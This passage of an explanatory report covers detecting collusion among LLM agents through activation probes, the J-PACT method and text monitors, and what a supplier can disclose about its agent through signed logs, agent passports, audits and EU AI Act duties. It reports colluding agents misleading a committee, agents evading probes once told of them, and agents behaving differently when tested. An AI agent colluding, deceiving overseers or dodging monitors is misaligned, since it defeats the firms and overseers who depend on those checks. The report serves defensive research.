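In all these experiments, the monitor has access to every agent's activations. Rose and colleagues call this a strong assumption. The assumption is realistic for a company that runs all its agents on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and for a developer testing a system before release.

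### Comparing agents with one another

A probe has to be trained on labelled examples of collusion, and nobody can supply examples of tactics they haven't thought of. Molinari and Bettineschi's method, J-PACT, needs no labelled examples. It looks for two agents whose activations share something that the other agents' activations lack.

To make the comparison meaningful, J-PACT first translates activations into words. It uses the Jacobian lens, a tool that estimates which words a pattern at a middle layer would make the model more likely to produce later. This turns an agent's activations into a short list of words, with weights rescaled to add up to 1.

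Suppose that the word "mislead" has a weight of 0.2 for agents A and B, 0 for C and 0.05 for D. The strength with which two agents share a word is the square root of the product of their weights, which is 0.2 for A and B. A and B each share the word with C at a strength of 0 and with D at 0.1, an average of 0.05. The contrast for A and B is their shared strength minus this average, or 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.15. If all four agents gave "liver" a weight of 0.2 because they were discussing a transplant, the contrast would be zero.

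J-PACT averages these contrasts over words, layers and rounds of conversation, and the score of the highest pair becomes the score of the run. Molinari and Bettineschi tested it on four models, with NARCBench's probes and a fixed list of suspicious words for comparison. The average AUROCs were:

| Detector | Core | Transfer | Stego |
|---|---|---|---|
| NARCBench probes, trained on labelled examples | 0.993 | 0.729 | 0.999 |
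| J-PACT | 0.921 | 0.519 | 0.991 |
| Fixed word list | 0.745 | 0.652 | 1.000 |

On Core, J-PACT did nearly as well as the trained probes, and it improved from 0.78 after one round of discussion to 0.92 after three. The Stego results are weaker evidence for J-PACT, because a list of 18 words did just as well.

When J-PACT detected collusion on Core, it split the four agents into the correct pairs 99% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. But it couldn't identify which pair was colluding, because with only four agents, each pair's only outsiders are the other pair.

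The method failed on Transfer because honest agents there have different jobs. Two reviewers have more in common with each other than with the developer whose code they review, whether or not anyone is colluding. J-PACT also requires all the agents to be instances of one model, since the activations of different models aren't directly comparable. The firm's ordering agent and the supplier's pricing agent have different jobs and probably run on different models, so J-PACT couldn't compare them even if the supplier shared every activation.

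Molinari and Bettineschi also report that 86 of 100 DeepSeek-V4-Flash colluders had words for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse in their readouts before they replied. When the same agents were given honest instructions, these words appeared in 33 cases. But the researchers chose the words from those that were unusually common in the colluders' readouts, so some difference was almost inevitable. The colluders had also just read an instruction to mislead the committee, so the words might reflect that instruction more than any intention to follow it.

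### Instruction or decision?

*What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tests this second possibility for probes. In NARCBench, every colluder has an instruction to collude and no honest agent does. A probe could therefore get a perfect score by detecting the instruction, even if it learned nothing about what the agent had decided.

Mohsin and Rahman built a larger benchmark of 2,500 committee discussions and 1,476 code reviews, mostly with Qwen3-14B. Its most important addition is a group of refusers, agents that get the same instruction to collude as the colluders but decline. A probe trained by NARCBench's recipe couldn't distinguish colluders from refusers (AUROC 0.46). They also rebuilt AcMAS, another published detector, which flags agents whose activations differ from those of normal agents. It flagged 88% of colluders and 85% of refusers.

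One remedy is to include refusers among the honest examples when training the probe. A probe trained this way separated the two groups perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but their prompts still differed, because each refuser's prompt contained a note that it had declined. When the researchers removed the instruction, the note and the private messages and rescored the same public messages, the AUROC fell to 0.61. It fell less on code review and with two other models, to between 0.75 and 0.80.

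Removing text also gives the probe inputs unlike those it was trained on, which could explain some of the fall. Another comparison avoids this problem by looking at runs in which agents received the instruction but made no private deal and didn't vote for the target. At a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the probe still flagged 59% of these runs, compared with 90% of the runs in which the colluders acted.

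The timing of a test can inflate its results too. A monitor that scores a committee after the vote only needs to look for votes for the target. A rule that did only this reached an AUROC of 0.990 after the vote but detected nothing before it. Mohsin and Rahman say that NARCBench scores Core after the vote. Rose and colleagues describe the timing inconsistently, saying in one place that the readings come from the three rounds of discussion and in another that they come from the final vote. They also kept only the collusion runs in which both colluders voted as instructed, so their results leave out attempts that failed at that stage.

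### Why text monitors missed so much

Before the vote, Mohsin and Rahman's improved probe caught 86% of collusion attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Language models that read the public discussion caught 10% to 25%, and trained text classifiers caught about 20%.

The text monitors may have missed attempts because the public messages contained too little evidence. In 57% of attempts, no colluder argued for the target in public before the vote. To test how much the public arguments revealed, the researchers labelled which option each message supported and trained a classifier on every member's position in every round. The classifier caught 5% of all attempts. It caught none of the attempts in which no colluder had publicly argued for the target, while the probe caught 77% of them.

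Seeing inside the agents therefore added a lot in this experiment, but mostly by revealing an instruction. An operator who can read the agent's prompts, as the pump firm can, could find the instruction there, so a probe would mainly help if the instruction was hard to recognise. The probe detected more wordings of the instruction than a simple word-count classifier, which read the prompts and caught 49% of the committee attempts. A person or a capable language model reading the same prompts would presumably do much better than the classifier.

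### Which results survive

Mohsin and Rahman went on to test whether activations contain anything about the agent's decision. They gave agents an instruction to collude and told them that whether to go along was up to them. Since agents that joined and agents that refused had the same prompt, a probe trained on these two groups couldn't rely on the instruction. They call it the decision probe. Here are its AUROCs next to those of the improved probe:

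| Comparison | Improved probe | Decision probe |
|---|---|---|
| Agents that joined or refused, given a free choice | 0.86 | 0.98 |
| Instructed colluders and refusers, full context | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| Instructed colluders and refusers, instruction removed | 0.61 | 0.73 |

The decision leaves a trace in the activations, but the trace is too faint for a reliable alarm. Even after training on more kinds of honest examples, the decision probe caught only 45% of attempts at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Training it on more examples of agents that joined didn't help.

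If one conversation in 1,000 involved collusion, 100,000 conversations would contain 100 cases. The probe would catch 45 of them and raise about 1,000 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in 23 would be genuine. The firm could use such a probe to choose which logs a person should read, but letting it block orders automatically would be a bad idea.

In another test, the researchers trained the goal of colluding into some agents' weights and gave every agent the same honest prompt. The improved probe separated these agents from similarly trained honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995, while the two text monitors in this test reached 0.76 and 0.81 on the public messages. The probe still reached 0.991 on messages the colluders wrote before any of them had publicly argued for the target. This is probably the strongest evidence that activations can reveal something missing from both the prompt and the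 public text.

The result covers only ten scenarios, and the probe may have detected some other trace of the training, such as the style of the replies. The alarm threshold also didn't carry over. At the setting meant to give 1% false alarms, the improved probe flagged every run with collusive agents, but also 21% to 28% of the honest runs.

Removing the probe's direction from the colluders' activations while they wrote reduced successful collusion from 41% to 26% of runs. Removing a random direction made almost no difference, so the model seems to use whatever the probe detects. Adding the direction to refusers' activations didn't make them collude, which suggests that the direction represents having the goal more than deciding to act on it.

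NARCBench's results are still evidence that a probe can recognise agents instructed to collude, including in new kinds of task, but they don't show that it can recognise a decision to collude. Mohsin and Rahman's experiments didn't include the card game, so they don't challenge the probe's advantage over transcript readers in that game. However, the colluders in the card game also had different instructions from the honest players. J-PACT's results have the same limitation.

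Collusion that nobody instructed is even harder to detect. Rose and colleagues tested their probes on 480 rounds in which pairs of agents checked each other's work, sometimes approving work they couldn't have verified. Three of the five methods did no better than guessing, and the best reached an AUROC of 0.73. A language model found an open statement of collusion in only 2 of the 229 collusive rounds. Some of the approvals, however, may have been poor judgement rather than collusion.

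Mohsin and Rahman's probe also did no better than guessing on published conversations from a similar experiment. The agents in those conversations discussed their collusion openly, and a simple text classifier scored 0.89, so access to the text was more useful there than access to the activations.

Agents that know about a probe can also be harder to catch. When Mohsin and Rahman told agents that a monitor was reading their internal state, the share of attempts caught at a fixed threshold fell from 87% to 71%, and to 55% when the colluders were also told to evade the monitor. Much of this loss came from a general drop in scores, and resetting the threshold recovered much of it. The researchers didn't test agents trained to evade a probe, which might be harder to catch.

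### Detection across organisations

The pump firm can't run a probe on the pricing agent, and the suppliers that compete for its orders can't run probes on one another's agents. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a detector for this situation. It would check whether the agents' messages, tool calls and timing are statistically linked to outcomes such as who wins each contract.

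Ghanem has not yet reported any detection results. The figures in the tables, including those that compare the detector with a probe, are placeholders. Ghanem does prove that no monitor using traces can do much better than chance if the colluders' behaviour is statistically close enough to honest behaviour.

Most measurements of monitors without internal access come from systems in which one operator could see every agent's messages. In a study by Makins and colleagues (2026), which Mohsin and Rahman summarise, attacks divided among several agents got past monitors that checked one agent at a time, unless the defender knew which agents belonged together. A monitor working across companies may lack this information and some of the messages.

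### When only some agents are transparent

None of these experiments gives a monitor the activations of some agents and only the messages of others. Rose and colleagues note that NARCBench could support hybrid detection, but leave hybrid methods to future work. Their results with every agent's activations, and the results of transcript readers with none, don't show how well a monitor would do with activations from only some agents.

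Reading half the agents may give a monitor more than half the benefit of reading them all, because collusion takes at least two agents and recognising one of them may be enough. If two of four agents collude and the monitor can read two chosen at random, it has a five-in-six chance of reading at least one colluder. Peak Suspicion would work with scores from only the two readable agents, but the Deception Split would need a new definition, and J-PACT needs at least three comparable agents.

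In practice the transparent agents aren't a random selection, because the firm can read only its own. It might notice if its ordering agent had agreed to overpay the supplier. But if two suppliers' pricing agents fixed their prices, the ordering agent would be their victim, and its activations might contain nothing about the arrangement beyond what the quotes already showed.

The probes would also face conditions the experiments didn't cover. In the main NARCBench runs, all the agents in a group used the same model. The firm's ordering agent talks to agents built on other models, which could shift its probe scores even when everyone is honest. When Mohsin and Rahman moved a probe between committee votes and code reviews, it still ranked runs well, but a threshold set for 1% false alarms produced 2.5% in one direction and 4% in the other. The firm could reset the threshold using ordinary conversations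 with its suppliers. This requires no examples of collusion, but it assumes those conversations were honest.

An experiment on mixed systems could reuse much of the existing material. Researchers could score the same conversations using no activations, then those of one agent, two agents and so on up to all of them. They would need to include refusers, score every attempt before its outcome, and use different models for the transparent and non-transparent agents. The choice of which agents to make transparent would also matter, since a monitor that can read a colluder has a much easier task than one that can read only the victim.

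## What can a third party disclose without opening its agent?

The pump firm can learn more about the pricing agent only from what the supplier is willing to disclose. The supplier has good reasons to disclose very little, even though the firm can reasonably ask for more.

### The supplier's case for staying closed

The supplier's pricing agent bargains against the firm. Its memory might contain the lowest price the supplier will accept, the current stock and a note that the firm seems pressed for time. If the firm could read that memory, its ordering agent would offer the lowest acceptable price every time. With the same access, a competitor posing as a customer could copy the agent's design.

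The memory also contains information about other customers' business. The supplier may have promised the buyer who paid €39 to keep that price confidential. Chan and colleagues point out that information about an agent can also be information about its users, and that data protection law may cover its logs. Many business customers want less recording, and some vendors offer them language models with no logging.

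Keeping an agent's instructions secret also provides some security. An attacker who has the instructions can test attacks on a copy of the agent until one works, and the attacker may be another agent. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes negotiating agents that find a flaw in a counterpart and build a strategy to exploit it.

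Heavy disclosure duties could drive suppliers away altogether. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, warns that suppliers may withhold their products from sensitive fields such as medicine if the duties look uncertain or excessive. (The paper belongs to a series that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which could face such duties themselves.)

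### The firm's case for more access

If the firm's ordering agent accepts a bad deal, the firm owes the money. Reid and colleagues note that an organisation can't reverse a commitment by itself once another organisation has received it. It needs the other side's cooperation, a contract clause or a court, and all of these are much slower than the agents.

Observing the agent's behaviour doesn't give the firm enough information to prevent such a deal. The agent could behave well for a thousand orders and change on the next, and the firm's trace can't show whether past orders affected a price. Someone with access to the agent's inputs and program might find out in an afternoon. The supplier's word is weak evidence because the supplier profits if the firm believes it.

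The two cases conflict less than they seem to. The supplier's best arguments are against letting a customer read the agent's memory. They are much weaker against letting an auditor read it and report only a conclusion, or against providing a signed statement of a single fact. The security argument still applies, because each extra reader could leak what they read.

Reid and colleagues also advise against demanding that other organisations' agents be fully inspectable. They suggest monitoring the whole population of agents for patterns that no participant can see alone, such as prices rising together. That could expose a cartel, but it wouldn't tell the firm why the pricing agent refused its order.

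### Identifiers and activity logs

An agent identifier shows which agent produced a message. If the supplier signs each message with a secret key, the firm can prove that the quote of €41 came from the holder of that key. The firm has to trust whoever linked the key to the supplier, and trust the supplier to keep the key safe. An identifier lets the firm attribute a broken rule to the right company, but it doesn't show whether the agent broke a rule, what state it is in or why it acted. Identifiers can also make it hard for people to switch to another company's agent. Chan and colleagues warn that services might turn away agents that don't come from approved companies.

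Chan and colleagues propose attaching an "agent card" to the identifier. Their card can hold more than A2A's agent card, including test results, past incidents, and the agent's tools and memory system. If the card stated that the pricing agent keeps no memory between orders and can't query sales records, the firm could nearly rule out that the agent counts orders, provided the card was accurate and the order numbers didn't reveal the count.

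Activity logs record an agent's inputs and outputs, and can include its tool calls, memory changes and reasoning. The firm would learn much of what it wants to know about the pricing agent's state from a log entry showing that the agent looked up its stock at 15:40 and found 600 valves. But it couldn't tell from that entry whether low stock caused the refusal. The firm also has to trust that the log is accurate and complete.

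Access to logs can be partial. Chan and colleagues suggest varying the detail, from totals to records without names to full records, and the quantity, from every record to a few that someone requests for a compelling reason. The firm could ask for the records from the ten minutes before the refusal, with other customers' names removed. In a small market, removing names may not do much to hide customers' identities, since anyone in the trade might recognise an order for 20,000 valves.

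### Signed records and single facts

A supplier could edit its log after a dispute begins. A tamper-evident log helps reveal such edits because each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the previous entry. If the supplier changes an entry, the fingerprint in the next one no longer matches. The supplier could recompute every later fingerprint, but if it has been sending the latest one to the firm each evening, the new fingerprints won't match those the firm already has.

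Reid and colleagues recommend that each organisation sign the records of its own agents' actions and that a shared log combine these records. They point out that a signature proves that the signer committed to the record, not that the action happened. Signed messages help to settle whether an agent broke a rule, because neither side can later deny what it sent. But the supplier could leave a stock lookup out of its records, and the firm's own log wouldn't reveal the omission.

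Records can also show what an agent had permission to do. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) presents the Open Agent Passport, a signed file that lists an agent's capabilities and limits. Whenever the agent tries to use a tool, a program outside the language model compares the request with the passport and a written policy. The program allows or denies the request and signs a record of the decision, in a median time of 53 milliseconds.

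This could help with the rule against using past orders to set prices. If the passport doesn't cover the order-history database, the program denies every query to it. A complete set of records with no approved query to that database would be evidence that the agent never read it. Past orders could still reach the agent through its prompt, its memory or a "loyal customer" field in a database it may read.

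Uchibeke assumes that the supplier's software calls the check before every tool use, that the check applies the policy exactly and that nobody has stolen the signing keys. The firm can't confirm from outside that every tool use went through the check. In a public contest with a $5,000 bounty, attackers manipulated the model 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but none of 879 attempts succeeded under a restrictive one. This is good evidence that persuasion doesn't get an agent past a fixed limit, although Uchibeke's own company develops the system. The contest provides no evidence about a supplier that falsifies its own records.

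A supplier can also certify one fact and keep the rest private. Reid and colleagues give the example of an agent that certifies it has sufficient funds without revealing its balance. The pricing agent could certify at 10:02 that the supplier has at least 500 valves, without giving the total. This would give the firm the part of the agent's state it cares about most while revealing little else. The firm would still have to trust the supplier's stock count.

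### Update notices and test results

A contract could require the supplier to announce every change to the agent's model, instructions or tools. The firm couldn't answer its questions about the agent from these notices, but it would know when its earlier answers might no longer hold. After each notice, it would restart its count of clean orders and check whether its hidden Markov model still predicted the agent's replies.

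The firm has to trust the supplier to send the notice, and the supplier can announce only the changes it knows about. If the supplier rents its model, it needs the model's vendor to promise to notify it of changes too.

Test results are evidence of how often an agent breaks a rule, but anyone relying on them must trust that the supplier tested the agent it actually runs and reported every test. An agent that breaks 3% of its quotes has about a 5% chance of completing 100 test orders without a failure. If the supplier runs this 100-order test 20 times and publishes only the best result, there is a 62% chance that the published result shows no failures.

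Joint tests reduce this problem. Reid and colleagues propose a shared test environment where all the organisations enter their agents and see the results. This also tests the agents in combination, which no single company can do. Without a shared environment, the firm can build stand-ins for the pricing agent, but the results depend on the firm's guesses about how that agent works. An agent that recognises the test environment may also behave differently outside it.

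### Auditors and vendor-run probes

An independent auditor could examine what the supplier won't show a customer, and could test causes in a way the other disclosures don't allow. To find out why the agent refused at 15:41, the auditor could restore its state from that minute and rerun it 20 times with the note about the hurried customer and 20 times without. If the agent refused 18 times with the note and 3 times without it, the note almost certainly made refusal more likely. The firm would learn this without seeing the lowest price or anyone else's orders.

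The firm would have to trust the auditor's skill and independence, even though the supplier would probably pay the fee. It would also have to trust that the auditor examined the same agent that serves customers. The test is possible only if the supplier saved the agent's state and can still run the old model, and the conclusion may not hold after the next update.

The supplier could instead run a probe on its agent's activations during each negotiation and send the firm only a verdict, such as "no sign of collusion". The firm would get a hint about the agent's state without seeing its activations. But the supplier would choose the probe and the threshold, and might have trained the agent to avoid detection.

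Even from an honest supplier, a clean verdict would be weak evidence against collusion. Mohsin and Rahman's decision probe caught 45% of attempts. If the firm initially put the probability of collusion at 10%, a clean verdict from a similar probe would lower it only to about 6%.

The firm might also doubt that the supplier ran the probe at all. Uchibeke describes Proof-of-Guardrail, a system that runs a safety check in a trusted execution environment. This is a sealed area of a computer that can issue a cryptographic proof of what ran inside it. Running a probe there would prove that the probe ran, but not that it detects collusion. It also wouldn't prove that the activations came from the negotiation, unless the model ran in the sealed area too.

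### Which disclosures reveal a changed model?

Suppose the supplier replaces the language model behind its pricing agent one night and keeps everything else the same.

| Disclosure | Would it reveal the new model? |
|---|---|
| Agent identifier | No, unless the attached card names the model and the supplier updates it |
| Activity log | Only if it records the model version or changes to the weights |
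| Signed records of authorised actions | No, because the new model uses the same passport |
| Certified stock level | No |
| Update notice | Yes, if the supplier knows about the change and reports it |
| Test results | Only if someone repeats the tests and the new model behaves measurably differently |
| Independent audit | Yes, if the auditor returns and compares the new model with the old one |
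| Verdict from a vendor-run probe | No, and the probe may stop working |

The last row is a trap. A probe trained on the old model could keep returning clean verdicts that no longer mean anything.

The firm can look for a change itself by repeating a fixed set of requests. Suppose it sends 200 each month, and the agent normally declines 10% of them. If a new model declined 20%, the firm would probably notice, because the difference is about 2.8 times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference). It would probably miss a rise to 12%, a difference of only 0.6 standard errors. Even a clear difference wouldn't prove that the model had changed, because a stock shortage could have the same effect.

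A fingerprint of the model's weights would be much better evidence. If the model ran in a sealed environment that reported the fingerprint with each reply, replacing the model would change the fingerprint. The fingerprint would reveal nothing about how either model works. The supplier would have to host the model itself or find a vendor that offers such an environment. A changed prompt would go unnoticed unless the fingerprint also covered the prompt.

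### What agent protocols can express

The supplier could send most of these disclosures over A2A as ordinary data, but A2A doesn't define what most of them should contain. *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (Kang and Diponegoro, 2026) scored A2A and four other protocols on six features of group decision-making: membership, structured debate, voting, a record of minority views, escalation to a human, and a tamper-evident log for reconstructing decisions. Each feature earned two points for full support and one for partial support. No protocol scored more than 2 out of 12, and A2A scored 1, for partial support of membership.

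A purchase between two companies doesn't need a vote, so two of the gaps matter more to the pump firm than the total. A2A has no rule for when a decision must go to a person, and it has no tamper-evident log. An official extension adds IDs that link related messages across systems, but it doesn't reveal later edits.

A2A allows extensions that define new data and new task states, so the gaps may be easy to fill. In an assessment dated June 2026, Kang and Diponegoro found no extension that covered any of their six features. Uchibeke describes the Open Agent Passport as a proposed extension, but it deals with permission for individual actions, which isn't one of the six. A2A's guidance calls for agents to check authorisation before sensitive actions but doesn't specify how.

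ERC-8004, a draft standard for registering agents on the Ethereum blockchain, received a rating of partial support for audit because nobody can alter a blockchain's history undetected. A supplier with confidential customers could have reason to avoid the standard because the record is permanent.

### Records that reveal too much

Message records can reveal what kind of workflow agents are running, even without the messages' contents. Dangol (2026), in *From Privacy to Workflow Integrity*, combined sample A2A agents into nine kinds of workflow and recorded only which endpoints exchanged messages, when, in which direction and how much data they sent. A classifier using these records identified the kind of workflow 67% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. With only the first 30% of a workflow, it was correct 37% of the time.

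An observer who recognises a purchase that early could act before it is complete, for example by buying the valves first. In a live test environment, Dangol's simulated adversary nearly always managed to act first. However, Dangol assembled the workflows himself, and the classifier failed on workflow shapes it hadn't seen in training. Ordinary traffic between the parts of a large software system was at least as revealing, but it usually stays within one company, whereas agents' messages cross between companies and can trigger actions that no person reviews.

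The logs the firm wants would contain all this, plus names and prices. Fewer people could read them, but whoever ran a shared log could see the whole market's business. If competing suppliers could read the shared log, their agents could match one another's prices without exchanging messages.

Some protections against observers also work against monitoring. In Dangol's tests, giving agents a fresh identifier for each interaction made almost no difference by itself. Making message sizes and timing uniform reduced the classifier's accuracy from 6.0 to 4.2 times chance, and combining the two measures reduced it to chance. Dangol also wants communication to be deniable, so that no record can prove an agent took part. The two companies can't have both deniability and a signed log, because the log is meant to provide that proof.

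Each company could limit its exposure by keeping its own signed records, sending the other only a daily fingerprint of them, and revealing individual entries if there is a dispute.

### Supplier duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires suppliers to disclose some information, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. A system for buying valves is unlikely to qualify. Suppose instead that the firm builds a system to rank job applicants that uses another company's agent to score skills tests. Employment is one of the Act's high-risk fields, and as the system's provider, the firm would have legal duties for the whole system.

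The amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25* requires the two companies to specify, in a written agreement, the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the firm needs to comply with the Act. The duty covers suppliers of AI systems, models, tools, services, components and processes. Suppliers who publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model.

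The article doesn't specify whether the agreement must include logs, update notices or an audit. Schnurr sees some benefit in this flexibility but warns that the uncertainty could discourage investment. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms.

Article 25 sets more specific duties when one company turns another's product into a high-risk system, substantially changes a high-risk system or puts its own name on one. The original provider must then cooperate with the new provider. Since the 2026 amendment, this explicitly includes providing, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. The original provider is exempt if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one.

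These duties are closer to sharing test results and allowing limited audits than to giving open access, and the article doesn't mention weights, prompts or memory. Its trade-secret clause covers the duty to cooperate with a new provider but doesn't refer to the paragraph on written agreements. For those agreements, Schnurr cites Recital 88, which is part of the explanatory text before the Act's articles.

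None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in products already covered by EU safety law. A high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date must meet the new requirements only if its design later changes substantially. Cobalt's *Digital omnibus on AI* notes that the regulation doesn't define "substantial".

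Written agreements are also hard to arrange when agents choose services while they run. If the hiring system searches the web for an applicant's published work, the search company may not know that a high-risk system is using its service, and the firm is unlikely to have negotiated a contract with the search company. Schnurr leaves open whether such services should be exempt. The open-source exemption usually won't cover them, because a service that is free to use isn't necessarily open source.
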